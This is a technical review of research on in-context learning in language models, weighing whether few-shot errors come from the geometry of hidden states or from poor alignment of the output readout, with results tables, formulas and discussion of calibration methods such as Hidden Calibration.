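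Their main argument comes from comparing eight demonstrations with none. Accuracy, averaged over the six datasets, differs enormously:

| Model | No demonstrations | Eight demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.31% | 75.13% |
| Llama2-13B | 0.36% | 74.79% |
| Llama2-70B | 0.24% | 80.57% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.30% | 76.20% |

The probes, however, were almost as accurate without demonstrations as with them. Yang and colleagues infer that a model separates the classes from the query alone, and that alignment is the main bottleneck when the prompt has no demonstrations.

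Yang and colleagues then varied the few-shot prompt itself. As the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 24, separability hardly changed, while alignment and accuracy improved steadily and the effective dimension fell. Replacing random demonstrations with the training examples whose hidden states were closest to the query's also raised accuracy, again with stronger alignment and a lower effective dimension. These results bear more directly on why some few-shot prompts work better than others, since all the prompts compared contain demonstrations. Unlike Kirsanov and colleagues, however, they did not compare lucky and unlucky random sets of the same size.

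Yang and colleagues also improved accuracy without changing the network. They took the hidden states at a given layer, kept only the ten directions in which the states varied most around their average, and then applied the unembedding. Accuracy rose by more than ten points at some layers, especially soon after alignment began to increase. Discarding directions cannot add information about the classes, so the hidden states already contained that information and the unembedding had been extracting it poorly. For Llama2-70B, accuracy also rose in the final layers on SST-2, SUBJ, TREC and SNLI, but not on RTE or CB. The final-layer gains matter most because the model's actual answers come from there.

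*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (Choraria, Gerogiannis et al., May 2026) replicated the two phases on SST-2, AG News and TREC with Llama-3-8B. The paper proposes a model of memory in which the context first narrows down the candidates and the query then selects one, and the replication was meant to test whether a transformer works similarly. Separability again peaked in the early to middle layers, and alignment rose only in the final ones.

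The replication measured alignment differently, as the cosine between each hidden state and the unembedding vector of the correct label. A hidden state halfway between the vectors for "positive" and "negative" can have a high cosine with both. The cosine can therefore rise as soon as the model is about to output some label, even if it doesn't yet favor the correct one. The replication confirms that hidden states become separable by class before they move toward the label tokens, but it doesn't show that the model gets better at choosing between those tokens.

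### Answers that are not labels

An accuracy of 0.24% is strange for tasks with two to six possible answers. Three of the six datasets have two labels, two have three, and TREC has six. A model that picked a permitted label at random would average

$$\frac{3 \cdot \frac{1}{2} + 2 \cdot \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6}}{6} \approx 39\%.$$

Without demonstrations, then, the models err mainly because they hardly ever give a label, not because they confuse one label with another. The whole-vocabulary rule counts any output other than a label as an error. Choosing labels at random, without any information from the query, would gain Llama2-70B about 39 of the 80 points between its zero-shot and few-shot accuracy.

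This is unsurprising, because the prompts don't specify the question. In SUBJ, the model sees a sentence followed by "Type:", and only "subjective" or "objective" counts as correct. A person would probably fail this test too. Cho and colleagues give the example of "Donald Trump, label:", which a model completes with "President", a sensible answer, when the intended answer is "Male".

Yang and colleagues don't report accuracy among the label tokens alone, so we can't calculate exactly how much of the gap is stray-token error. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025), a later paper by three of the four authors, measured the share of answers that belong to the label set, which sets an upper limit on accuracy. With eight demonstrations, Llama3-8B gave a label nearly 100% of the time. Disabling the 3% of attention heads that contribute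 most to the label tokens cut this to about 20%. They conclude that poor accuracy without demonstrations comes mainly from a failure to recognise the set of labels.

Other experiments also suggest that the readout is the bottleneck. Choraria and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B spreads its probability over many tokens when the prompt has no demonstrations. When the prompt has demonstrations, the probability concentrates on the labels in the model's later layers. This happens even if the labels are wrong. When Liu labelled the demonstrations with five nonsense words such as "foo" and "bar", the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer.

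*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) had already divided the benefit of demonstrations into three parts: producing the right format, using the right set of labels, and telling the labels apart. Only the third depends on the label direction. The parts overlap somewhat, because a model that doesn't know the label set may also misjudge the input. Min and colleagues saw something like this even when the prediction was chosen only from the given labels. Using random English words as labels lowered performance mostly when the model predicted a label from the input. The drop was at most 2 points when the model instead judged how likely the input was given each label. The second method supplies the labels, so the model doesn't have to work out what they are.

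### How good the label direction already is

Another experiment by Choraria and colleagues lets us estimate how much of the problem without demonstrations lies in the label direction. For each query, they subtracted the hidden state without demonstrations from the hidden state with them. They averaged these differences over all queries to get a single vector $\bar c$, and added a multiple $\lambda \bar c$ of it to every hidden state without demonstrations. The score of token $v$ for query $i$ is then

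$$E_v \cdot h_i + \lambda\, E_v \cdot \bar c.$$

The second term is the same for every query. It can make "positive" and "negative" more likely than all other tokens and shift the balance between them by a fixed amount, so it can remove stray-token error and threshold error. It cannot change direction error, because the label direction still ranks the queries in the same order, or geometry error, because the hidden states keep their positions relative to one another.

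This addition reached about 86% accuracy on SST-2, compared with about 95% for ordinary few-shot prompting. Some threshold along the label direction must therefore classify at least 86% of the queries correctly, even though the model produced their hidden states without seeing any demonstrations. Direction error and geometry error together account for at most 14 points. Nearly all of the remaining error without demonstrations must come from stray tokens or a bad threshold.

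Two things limit what the 86% shows. First, it is the best result from the many values of $\lambda$ and combinations of layers that Choraria and colleagues tried. They could take the hidden states from one layer and $\bar c$ from another, so the estimate need not apply to the final layer. Second, accuracy was much lower on AG News and TREC, which have four and six labels, although full few-shot prompting also did worse there. The label direction may well be a larger problem on such tasks.

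The estimate is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that the label direction is poorly aligned without demonstrations, because "poorly" there means compared with few-shot prompts. For two classes with bell-shaped distributions of equal width, 86% accuracy requires a mean-based alignment of only about 2.2. The label direction can therefore be much less aligned than it is with few-shot prompts and still classify most reviews correctly once the threshold is right.

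Cho and colleagues provide better evidence that the link between the hidden states and the words can be the problem. They inserted a filter into one layer of Llama-3.2-1B and trained it to produce correct answers on SST-2 without demonstrations. The filter compresses the hidden state to a few numbers, then expands them back into a full-length vector for the remaining layers. Accuracy was near zero without the filter, and a filter that kept at most two dimensions raised it substantially.

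Cho and colleagues then changed the required answers from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B". Retraining only the second half of the filter gave 84% accuracy, retraining only the first half gave 0%, and retraining both gave 88%. The numbers extracted by the first half were evidently still a good summary of the sentiment, and only their translation into words had to change. This shows that a model can represent the relevant distinction and still express none of it. It doesn't show that the unembedding itself is at fault, because the filter sits in the middle of the network and is trained on labelled reviews.

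### What this means for the good and bad prompts

Stray tokens may also have affected Kirsanov and colleagues' results, since they too scored the whole vocabulary. Their test set has five equally common classes, so always answering "Joy" would give 20% accuracy, but accuracy in the worst runs was below 10%. If the labels the model gave in those runs were right at least as often as random guesses, more than half of its answers were not labels.

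"Category:" doesn't specify that the category is an emotion, and every sentence also has a topic and an intent, so a model might answer "Technology" for the sentence about the printer. It might also answer "Happiness" where the label is "Joy". Kirsanov and colleagues don't report how often this happened, or how accurate the runs would have been if answers had been restricted to the five labels.

The same problem complicates the comparison with instructions. The instruction lists all five permitted answers, but a prompt with fewer than five demonstrations leaves out at least one, so the model has to guess a label it has never seen. Some of the instruction's advantage probably comes from this list. Likewise, training a soft prompt teaches the model which words to use as well as how to choose between them.

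Stray tokens are also a failure of alignment, so the geometric explanation still doesn't account for those runs. But if stray tokens are the main problem, we only need to ignore every token that isn't a label, which is a much simpler fix than the phrase "poor readout alignment" suggests. Correcting a wrong label direction would require a new classifier or different hidden states.

Zhao and colleagues saw large swings in accuracy even though they scored only the label tokens, so stray tokens can't have caused those swings. But stray tokens may have caused many of the errors in Kirsanov and colleagues' runs, so their comparison of best and worst runs doesn't show whether capacity stays constant during such swings.

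Kirsanov and colleagues infer misalignment without measuring it. They find that capacity does not explain the differences in accuracy, so they attribute the unexplained part to the readout. That part includes errors from a wrong direction, a wrong threshold and stray tokens. Measuring capacity cannot distinguish between these errors. They acknowledge this gap and propose that future work compare independently trained classifiers with the model's own unembedding.

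Yang and colleagues do measure alignment, and their comparison of 4 to 24 demonstrations largely avoids the problem of stray tokens. If Llama3-8B almost always outputs a label with eight demonstrations, the improvement from eight to 24 must come mostly from choosing better between the labels. The comparison is therefore the best evidence in either paper that the label direction itself matters.

However, Yang and colleagues' alignment scores also respond to geometry. Suppose two bell-shaped classes of equal width have a mean-based alignment of 2, which allows 84% accuracy. Now let every hidden state move halfway towards the average of its class. The score doubles to 4 and accuracy rises to 98%, although the line between the class averages points the same way as before. A probe that uses thousands of dimensions may already have been close to its maximum accuracy, so measured separability would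 barely change. The effective dimension would usually fall, as Yang and colleagues observed. Their measures would record this as better alignment, although the change was that the points in each class had moved closer together.

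## The case that representational geometry sets the limit

According to the geometric explanation, in-context learning depends on changes of this kind, in which each class contracts and moves away from the others. Xiong and colleagues argue that a model learns a task from demonstrations only if it can rearrange its hidden states to separate the classes, and that the arrangement it acquired in pretraining determines which tasks allow this. The failed prompts of Kirsanov and colleagues had ample capacity, but those experiments kept the task fixed, whereas Xiong and colleagues vary it.

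### Classification as untangling

The idea comes from research on vision. Two photographs of the same dog from different angles can produce very different patterns on the retina, while a dog and a cat in the same pose produce similar ones. The class manifolds for dogs and cats are tangled together on the retina, and no flat boundary separates them. Successive areas of the visual cortex transform the patterns until a flat boundary can separate the two classes, and the layers of deep networks do something similar. Most of the processing in classification is this untangling, and the final readout is simple.

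Xiong and colleagues apply this to in-context learning. The model's weights are fixed, so any untangling specific to a new task must come from the demonstrations, which affect the hidden states of later sentences through attention. If the account is right, capacity and signal-to-noise ratio should rise as demonstrations accumulate, while radius and dimension fall. These changes should be weak or absent when the model fails to learn.

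### Labels made from the model's own hidden states

With labels such as "positive" and "negative", it's hard to tell whether a model has learned from the demonstrations or merely recognised a familiar task. Xiong and colleagues therefore used labels that have no name in ordinary language. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method to test whether models can report on and control their own activations.

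To label a sentence, they average the hidden states of its tokens at a chosen layer, which gives one vector $h$. They then choose a direction $w$ and set

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h > 0, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Seven of the directions are principal components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512 of the sentence vectors. Component 1 is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all earlier ones. The eighth direction comes from a logistic classifier trained on the dataset's labels, such as whether an action is morally acceptable. Xiong and colleagues repeated this at five layers spread through each model.

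The prompt presents the task as a neurofeedback experiment with 500 sentences. The user repeatedly writes "Say something.", and each reply contains a sentence and its score, 0 or 1. At each score, Xiong and colleagues compared the model's preference for "0" and "1" given everything before it, so a single prompt shows how accuracy changes from no demonstrations to 499. For every combination of layer and direction, they ran 100 sequences of sentences, then ran each again with every 0 and 1 swapped, so a general preference for "1" can't raise the average accuracy.

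Eight instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, did the task on sentences about everyday morality. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also did it on four other datasets, including SST-2.

### Strong directions and weak ones

Accuracy rose quickly for the logistic-regression direction and for components 1, 2, 4 and 8. It rose much more slowly for components 32, 128 and 512 and remained far lower, even after hundreds of demonstrations. The pattern was the same at all five layers.

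The geometry of the final layer followed accuracy. For the directions that the models learned, capacity and signal-to-noise ratio rose with the number of demonstrations, and radius and dimension fell. For the weak directions, capacity stayed low, the signal-to-noise ratio stayed near zero, and radius and dimension changed little or even rose slightly. The correlations with accuracy were:

| Final-layer measure | Eight models, one dataset | One model, five datasets |
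|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Dimension | −0.87 | −0.58 |
| Radius | −0.78 | −0.55 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.71 | 0.34 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that a model can fail to learn a task because it was given too few demonstrations or because the task doesn't match the structure the model acquired in pretraining.

The correlations are weaker in the second column. A correlation of 0.83 means capacity accounts for 69% of the variation in accuracy, but 0.52 means only 27%. Both columns also pool results across different numbers of demonstrations. Accuracy and capacity both rise along the prompt for the easy directions, so anything else that grew along the prompt would correlate with accuracy too. A correlation across tasks at a fixed number of demonstrations would be better evidence.

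### Why a separable label can be hard to learn

Each of these labels is perfectly separable at the layer that defines it, because the boundary perpendicular to $w$ makes no errors. This is as true for component 512 as for component 1. The failures on weak directions therefore show that linear separability somewhere in the network isn't enough for a model to learn a label.

Another result from Xiong and colleagues suggests why. They compared the models' answers with those of six simple learning rules, which received the final-layer sentence vectors and labels in the same order. The best predictor of the models' answers was a prototype learner, which averages the vectors of each class seen so far and assigns a new sentence to the class with the nearer average. The other rules included one that copies the label of the most similar earlier sentence and several that gradually adjust a linear boundary.

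A prototype learner has trouble with weak directions even when the classes don't overlap at all. Suppose the sentence vectors have independent, bell-shaped coordinates along the principal components, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, and the label is the sign of coordinate $k$. The true class averages then differ only along component $k$. But averages computed from $m$ examples per class also differ by chance along every other component, and these chance differences are largest where the variance is largest. Let $r$ be the typical size of the useful part of the learner's score divided by the typical size of the useless part. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, gives approximately

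$$r = \lambda_k \sqrt{\frac{4m}{\pi \sum_{j \neq k} \lambda_j^2}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan r}{\pi}.$$

The number of examples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda_k^2$, so a direction with a tenth of the variance needs about a hundred times as many examples. Suppose, for illustration, that component $k$ has $1/k$ of the variance of the first component. With 250 examples per class, the learner would reach about 99% on component 1, 83% on component 8, 63% on component 32, 53% on component 128 and 51% on component 512. This reproduces the main pattern in the experiment with no change in the hidden states and no fault in the readout.

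A more sophisticated learner could first rescale the vectors so that every direction had the same variance. All directions would then be equally easy to learn, but with 250 examples per class in 2,500 dimensions, accuracy on any of them would be only about 61%. Without some expectation about which directions matter, no learner can do much better, because too many boundaries fit the 500 examples. Favouring high-variance directions is sensible if the categories people care about tend to lie along them.

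Part of the failure on weak directions therefore comes from having too few examples for the number of directions to choose from. This supports the claim that the geometry inherited from pretraining limits what a model can learn from its prompt. But the limit differs from the one in the original geometric explanation, where the classes overlap and no boundary could separate them. Here a perfect boundary exists, but there are too few demonstrations to find it.

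Representational geometry doesn't account for all the errors. Xiong and colleagues report that the more flexible linear learners classified the same final-layer vectors more accurately than the language models did, so the vectors contained information about the labels that the models' answers didn't reflect. A readout failure could explain this, but the unembedding isn't necessarily responsible. The learners used averages over the tokens of a sentence, while the unembedding reads the hidden state just before the score. The information may have been lost before it reached that state.

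### Geometry as a consequence of success

Suppose a model's middle layers compute that the current sentence should be labeled 1. Later layers will carry that result, which separates the hidden states of "1" sentences from those of "0" sentences. Capacity would then rise with accuracy because the model has already solved the task, not because higher capacity made it more accurate. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) make the related complaint that Xiong and colleagues offer "only correlational links to behavior".

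Xiong and colleagues measured the geometry on the sentence's tokens, which come before the score, so producing the score can't have caused the geometry. But after hundreds of scored sentences, a model may well start predicting the score while it's still processing the sentence, and the geometry could reflect that prediction.

The choice of layer is a bigger problem for the causal claim. In a transformer, attention at each layer reads states that earlier layers have produced, and only the unembedding at the same token reads the final layer's output. The final-layer state of each token in a sentence therefore affects only the prediction of the next token, not the score that comes later, so the geometry of these states can't limit accuracy. At most, it resembles the geometry of earlier layers, whose states can affect the score. Measuring geometry at those layers, or at the token just before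 the score, would test the claim more directly.

The swapped labels raise another difficulty. Xiong and colleagues don't specify whether they grouped the hidden states by the scores shown in each prompt. If they did, every sentence belongs to class 0 in one run and class 1 in the other. Both runs produce identical hidden states at the start of the prompt, so the classes can't be separated there. They become separable only as the model uses the earlier scores to work out what the next one should be. Capacity would then largely measure how well the model had solved the task, and a strong correlation with accuracy would be almost inevitable. This problem disappears if they grouped the states by the side of the boundary on which each sentence falls.

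A link between geometry and success in one type of task may also fail to hold in another. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how straight the path of hidden states is from token to token in Gemma-2-27B. When the prompt was a random walk over a grid of words, the path became straighter as the walk grew longer, and straightness correlated at 0.87 with the model's preference for valid next words over invalid ones. In few-shot tasks, however, changes in straightness didn't track whether the model could solve the task. This is a reason not to assume that the correlations Xiong and colleagues found extend to ordinary few-shot prompts, although it doesn't contradict them, because straightness doesn't measure separability.

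### Changing the geometry directly

Interventions answer the objection better. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) adapts a reversal-learning task from neuroscience. Each session uses four made-up words, such as "baf" and "zir", and the correct response to each is "left" or "right". After 15 to 32 trials, the correct responses to all four words reverse without warning, and they keep reversing back and forth for up to 320 trials. The prompt lists every earlier trial with its correct response and reward, and the model chooses "left" or "right" for the next word.

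After a reversal, a model that learns each word separately has to relearn all four, while one that has learned the structure needs only one surprising outcome to reverse its responses to the other three. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model did better than chance on the second new word after each reversal. They ran 30 sessions on each of eleven open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Only 16.2% of the sessions showed inference, and larger models showed it more often.

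Zeng and Wang then compared the hidden states from sessions with and without inference, using only trials with correct answers. They left out the final layer because, they argued, the output vocabulary constrains its geometry too strongly. A linear classifier could identify the current word about 99% of the time in both kinds of session. But when models inferred the reversal, their representation of the current rule depended less on the particular word. Zeng and Wang showed this by training a classifier to tell the two rules apart on one pair of words and testing it on the other pair. It was right 75.4% of the time in sessions without inference and 85.0% in sessions with it.

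So far this is another correlation, but Zeng and Wang also trained the models in two ways:

| | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the second new word |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.2% | 45% |
| Training on geometry alone | 43.2% | 63% |
| Training to predict task sequences | 76.1% | 77% |

Training on task sequences improved both the geometry and the answers, so either could have caused the other. The geometric training is more informative because it never scored the model's output. For each combination of response and reward, it took the difference between the average hidden states under the two rules, then made these differences as parallel as possible. It did the same for differences between responses and between rewards. Accuracy rose by about 21 points when Zeng and Wang restricted this training to the higher layers, but only by about 5 points, which was not statistically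 significant, when they restricted it to the lower layers.

This is evidence that geometry can cause success. But the training sorted the hidden states by correct response, so it gave the models some information about the answers. It also changed the weights, which may have altered how later layers use the hidden states as well as how the states are arranged. Training on task sequences worked much better, so poor geometry of this kind was probably not the only thing limiting the models.

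In *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) changed a model's hidden states without changing its weights. They gave Ministral 3 3B, which accepts both images and text, nine labelled images and an unlabelled one to classify. The three classes had nonsense names such as "Rud" and "Baz", so the model had to rely on the examples. At a middle layer, they found a small set of directions, with an effective dimension of about 10, along which images of the same class cluster. The same directions worked for ten datasets, ranging from aircraft to satellite photographs.

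Removing fifteen of these dimensions from the hidden states lowered the model's accuracy from 82.4% to 69.5%, while removing 128 random dimensions lowered it by only 1.9 points. Doubling the hidden states' components along the fifteen dimensions raised accuracy by 3.9 points with three examples per class and by 7.5 points with one. This fits the account of strong and weak directions well, because doubling a component quadruples its variance, and a direction with more variance takes fewer examples to learn.

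De Senneville and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random labels on the example images. The class structure at the middle layer formed almost exactly as before. This structure can't result from the model answering correctly, since the model has no way to work out the right answer from random labels. But this also means that class separation doesn't depend on what the demonstrations teach. A simple classifier that compared the query with the class averages in this small subspace reached about 90%, well above the model's own 82.4%, so the model lost some of the available accuracy in later layers.

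David and Fomin gave models a stated rule instead of demonstrations. The rule put the days of the week in a new order, such as Wednesday before Monday, and they found that the models' hidden states for the days shifted to match it. They then replaced one day's hidden state with another's. The largest models answered with the day that followed the substituted one in the new order, so they were using the new arrangement. The effect was weaker or absent in smaller models.

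### Good geometry that a model fails to use

Even when a model arranges its hidden states well, it may not use the arrangement. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to positions on a grid or a line. They then gave four open models long sequences of these words, generated by moving between neighbouring positions. With enough context, the hidden states took on the layout of the grid, with similar states for words in neighbouring cells.

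When the models had to continue the sequence directly, they reliably chose a neighbor of the last word. When the same sequence appeared in the user's message and the models had to reply in a separate turn, they often failed to do so, even though the geometry was at least as good. Lepori and colleagues call such a representation inert, meaning a researcher can decode it from the hidden states but it plays no causal role in the model's response.

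A second experiment was closer to ordinary few-shot learning. After the sequence, the prompt gave examples of a simple rule, such as replacing each word with the one two cells below it. The models reached about 40% accuracy on a four-by-four grid and did worse in most other settings. When the prompt stated every word's coordinates explicitly, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not too hard to learn. Geometry was part of the problem, because the words' hidden states reflected the grid less faithfully in the few-shot examples, where the models needed it, than in the original sequence.

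### What kind of change a prompt makes

If the geometric explanation is right, a successful prompt has to rearrange the hidden states relative to one another. If alignment is the main problem, shifting or rotating all the states together could be enough. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) developed a way to separate these kinds of change. They asked a model two different questions about the same items, for example the topic and the emotion of 1,920 short stories. This gave two hidden states per story at every layer, both from the last token of the prompt. They then looked for a single map that would convert every story's first state into its second. They fitted each map on four fifths of the stories and tested it on the rest.

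They tried five types of map, each more flexible than the one before:

- **Translation** adds the same vector to every state, so $h$ becomes $h + b$.
- **A rigid map** can also rotate or reflect the whole cloud and change its overall size.
- **An axis-scaled map** can also stretch each axis by a different amount.
- **An affine map** multiplies the states by any matrix before adding a vector, so $h$ becomes $Mh + b$.
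- **A nonlinear map** is a small neural network.

Translations and rigid maps don't change the relative distances between states, so unlike the remaining three, they can't make a class more compact compared with its distance from other classes.

Across three language models, three vision-language models and six datasets of 1,000 to 1,920 items, translation explained the largest share of the change in hidden states. Allowing affine maps added the next largest share, and allowing nonlinear maps added little. To test the effect on behaviour, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave the model the first question, replaced the last token's hidden state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. Translation alone moved many answers towards the second question, and each more flexible type of map brought further improvement. Affine maps were the least flexible type that nearly reproduced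 the arrangement of the states under the second question.

In one example, Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a vision-language model, a photograph and asked for the capital of France, then mapped its hidden state towards the question of how many people were in the picture. After translation alone, the model answered "two" for one photograph after another, which was the right kind of answer but didn't distinguish between the pictures. After a rigid map, it gave different counts for different pictures, and for five of the seven listed photographs the count matched the answer it gave when they inserted the hidden state from the counting question itself. Because turning the cloud without rearranging it was enough to get most of these answers right, this is an alignment failure in the middle of the network, like the one that a quarter turn repaired in the four-state example.

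The additional gains from affine maps fit the geometric explanation better, since these maps change relative distances. But an affine map can't create linear separability. Multiplying the states by a matrix has the same effect on the scores as changing the readout, as in the shifted four-state example, and the added vector only moves the threshold. So if a linear boundary separates the mapped states, another linear boundary separates the original states equally well.

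To the extent that a prompt's effect is affine, the best possible linear classifier could already do just as well on the hidden states under the wrong question. The right question instead changed how prominent the distinction was relative to the other differences between the items. Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied only instructions without demonstrations, so examples may have a different effect. But their result agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that probes do almost as well without demonstrations as with them, and with the importance of strong directions in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

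## Whether another classifier on the same hidden states recovers the lost accuracy

If the alignment explanation is correct, a different classifier on the same hidden states should recover the lost accuracy. Researchers have tried several classifiers, from ones that only correct the label probabilities to ones that do not use the unembedding. Comparing them helps show how much of the loss comes from a wrong threshold and how much from a wrong direction.

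### What calibration can repair

The constants in Zhao and colleagues' correction are average label probabilities over three empty queries: "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. Call them $c_+$ for "Positive" and $c_-$ for "Negative". The logarithm of the ratio between two labels' probabilities is the difference between their scores, so "Positive" now wins when

$$(E_+ - E_-) \cdot h > \log \frac{c_+}{c_-}.$$

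With the 61.8% that GPT-3 gave "Positive" for "N/A", the threshold on the right would be about 0.48 instead of 0.

For one SST-2 prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the cut-off from 50% to 68% would have given 94% accuracy, so the label direction already separated the classes well. Across tasks, their correction raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points and reduced its variation between prompts. A good part of the instability in those early experiments therefore came from a badly placed threshold.

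Irrelevant text in the prompt can cause similar damage in vision-language models. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) added such text to the prompts of LLaVA-1.5-7B and described the effect on the model's scores as a rescaling plus a shift. Undoing both raised accuracy on held-out questions by 3.2 to 7.9 points on four benchmarks. A correction fitted on one benchmark also helped on the others.

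"Calibration" can also mean making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) trains a small transformer to predict the right confidence, then divides all the label scores by one positive number to match that prediction. This division never changes which label scores highest, so this kind of calibration can't recover lost accuracy.

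Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, argue that moving the threshold isn't enough when a model is badly misaligned. In their illustration, a model gets 30% on a two-way choice because its scores tend to point the wrong way. The best threshold gives only 50%, but reversing the scores as well gives 80%. Their method, supervised calibration, fits a slope and an intercept for each label $c$:

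$$L_c = w_c\, m_c + b_c,$$

where $m_c$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of label $c$ and that of a reference label. A negative slope $w_c$ reverses the model's preference.

The gain was largest on SST-5, which grades film reviews on a five-point scale. Three models averaged 22% accuracy there, barely better than guessing. With eight demonstrations, Qwen2-7B-Instruct reached 44%, compared with about 25% under other calibration methods. Gundem and colleagues attribute the difference to a negative slope.

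With two labels, even this method can only move the boundary or swap its sides. It can't tilt the boundary, which stays perpendicular to the label direction. With more labels, unequal slopes tilt the boundaries, but only within the few dimensions that the label vectors span, so the method can't use a class difference that lies outside those dimensions.

### Hidden Calibration

Cho, Inoue and colleagues (2024), in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, removed that limit. Their method, Hidden Calibration, has three steps:

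1. Write 16 prompts for each class, each with ordinary demonstrations and a query whose label is known, and record the final hidden state of each prompt.
2. Average the hidden states of each class.
3. Give a new query the label of the class whose average is nearest to its hidden state.

With class averages $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, a query is nearer to $\mu_A$ exactly when

$$(\mu_A - \mu_B) \cdot h > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\mu_A\|^2 - \|\mu_B\|^2\right).$$

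This classifier also draws a flat boundary, but it takes the direction from the data instead of the unembedding and sets the threshold halfway between the averages. It can therefore correct both a wrong direction and a wrong threshold. It doesn't score words, so stray tokens can't interfere.

Cho, Inoue and colleagues tested it on ten classification datasets with six models: GPT2-XL, OPT-2.7B, three sizes of Llama 2, and Llama 3-8B. They used macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes. A model that always gives the same label scores badly on this measure, even if that label is common.

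They compared the method with ordinary prompting, with three calibration methods and with kNN prompting, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2022. kNN prompting describes each query by its probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, then finds the labelled prompts with the most similar probabilities. With eight demonstrations, the average scores for three of the models were:

| Method | GPT2-XL | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2-6.9B |
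|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | 27.9 | 29.0 | 39.2 |
| Best calibration of label probabilities | 42.3 | 36.2 | 44.4 |
| kNN prompting | 38.1 | 44.3 | 52.9 |
| Hidden Calibration | 48.6 | 57.1 | 58.3 |

Hidden Calibration did best throughout. Cho, Inoue and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 20% over the strongest competing method. For Llama 2-6.9B with eight demonstrations, its lead over kNN prompting is 5.4 points, a relative improvement of 10%.

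They suggest that hidden states work better than vocabulary probabilities because the probabilities contain less information. But the unembedding has many more rows than columns, so the full set of vocabulary scores normally determines the hidden state exactly. Hidden states more likely work better because the two methods measure distance differently. The success of kNN prompting also shows that the probabilities of non-label words help distinguish the classes.

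### Where a new threshold is enough and where it isn't

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the scores of Llama 2-6.9B on five datasets:

| Task | Demonstrations | Ordinary prompting | Best calibration of label probabilities | Hidden Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4 | 69.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| Financial news | 4 | 37.9 | 39.3 | 68.8 |
| Question types (TREC) | 4 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 64.9 |
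| Entailment (RTE) | 8 | 36.0 | 51.9 | 55.8 |
| Hateful tweets | 8 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 54.0 |

On film reviews, calibration recovers almost as much accuracy as the new classifier does, so nearly all of the recoverable loss was threshold error. On financial news and TREC, calibration hardly helps, and the new classifier adds about 30 and 40 points respectively. On the last two tasks, even the new classifier does only slightly better than guessing, which would score about 50.

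Cho, Inoue and colleagues tested sensitivity to order using the same model and film-review dataset. They tried every order of four demonstrations, as well as different templates and different mixes of labels, and Hidden Calibration kept a high score with little variation in all three tests. The hidden states therefore still contained the information about sentiment under the worst orders, as the alignment explanation predicts. But a better threshold is nearly enough on this dataset, so the test provides little evidence about whether order also changes the direction.

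Some of the ordinary scores are suspiciously low. On AG News with eight demonstrations, Llama 2-6.9B scored 8.0 in every repeat, about what a model would get by giving every story the same label, while Hidden Calibration scored 59.2. Gains over a model that gives every input the same label are real, but they don't show how much a new classifier would add to a prompt that works.

The near-chance scores on RTE and hateful tweets are ambiguous in another way. The classes may overlap, but 16 examples per class may also be too few to estimate the averages. A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose two classes have the same spread in each of $D$ dimensions, and the distance between their true averages is $\Delta$ times that spread. With $m$ labelled prompts per class, the expected accuracy is roughly

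$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\left(\Delta^2 + \dfrac{2D}{m}\right)\left(1 + \dfrac{1}{2m}\right)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term $2D/m$ reflects the chance differences between averages that also hamper a prototype learner on weak directions. For $\Delta = 3$ and $D = 50$, the best possible boundary gets 93% right. The nearest-average rule gets about 64% with one example per class, 87% with 16 and 92% with 128. A new classifier that succeeds shows that the classes are separable, but one that fails with so few labels doesn't show that they overlap.

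### Overlap along each direction

A failed calibration doesn't prove that the direction was wrong, either. An empty query may simply give a poor estimate of the best threshold. Cho, Inoue and colleagues therefore used a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold. They took two classes at a time, computed the quantity by which a method chooses between them, such as the difference between the two label probabilities, and estimated how that quantity is distributed in each class. If the two distributions are $p_1$ and $p_2$, their overlap is

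$$S = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\, dx.$$

The overlap $S$ is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no values. If the classes are equally common, no rule based only on the quantity being compared can have an error rate below $S/2$. A misplaced threshold does not affect $S$, so a large overlap must come from a poor direction or from classes that overlap in every direction.

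The overlap was consistently high for the label probabilities, with or without calibration, and much lower for Hidden Calibration. Both methods started from the same hidden states, so the difference must come from direction error rather than the geometry. This is the paper's best evidence that the unembedding projects these states onto a poor direction.

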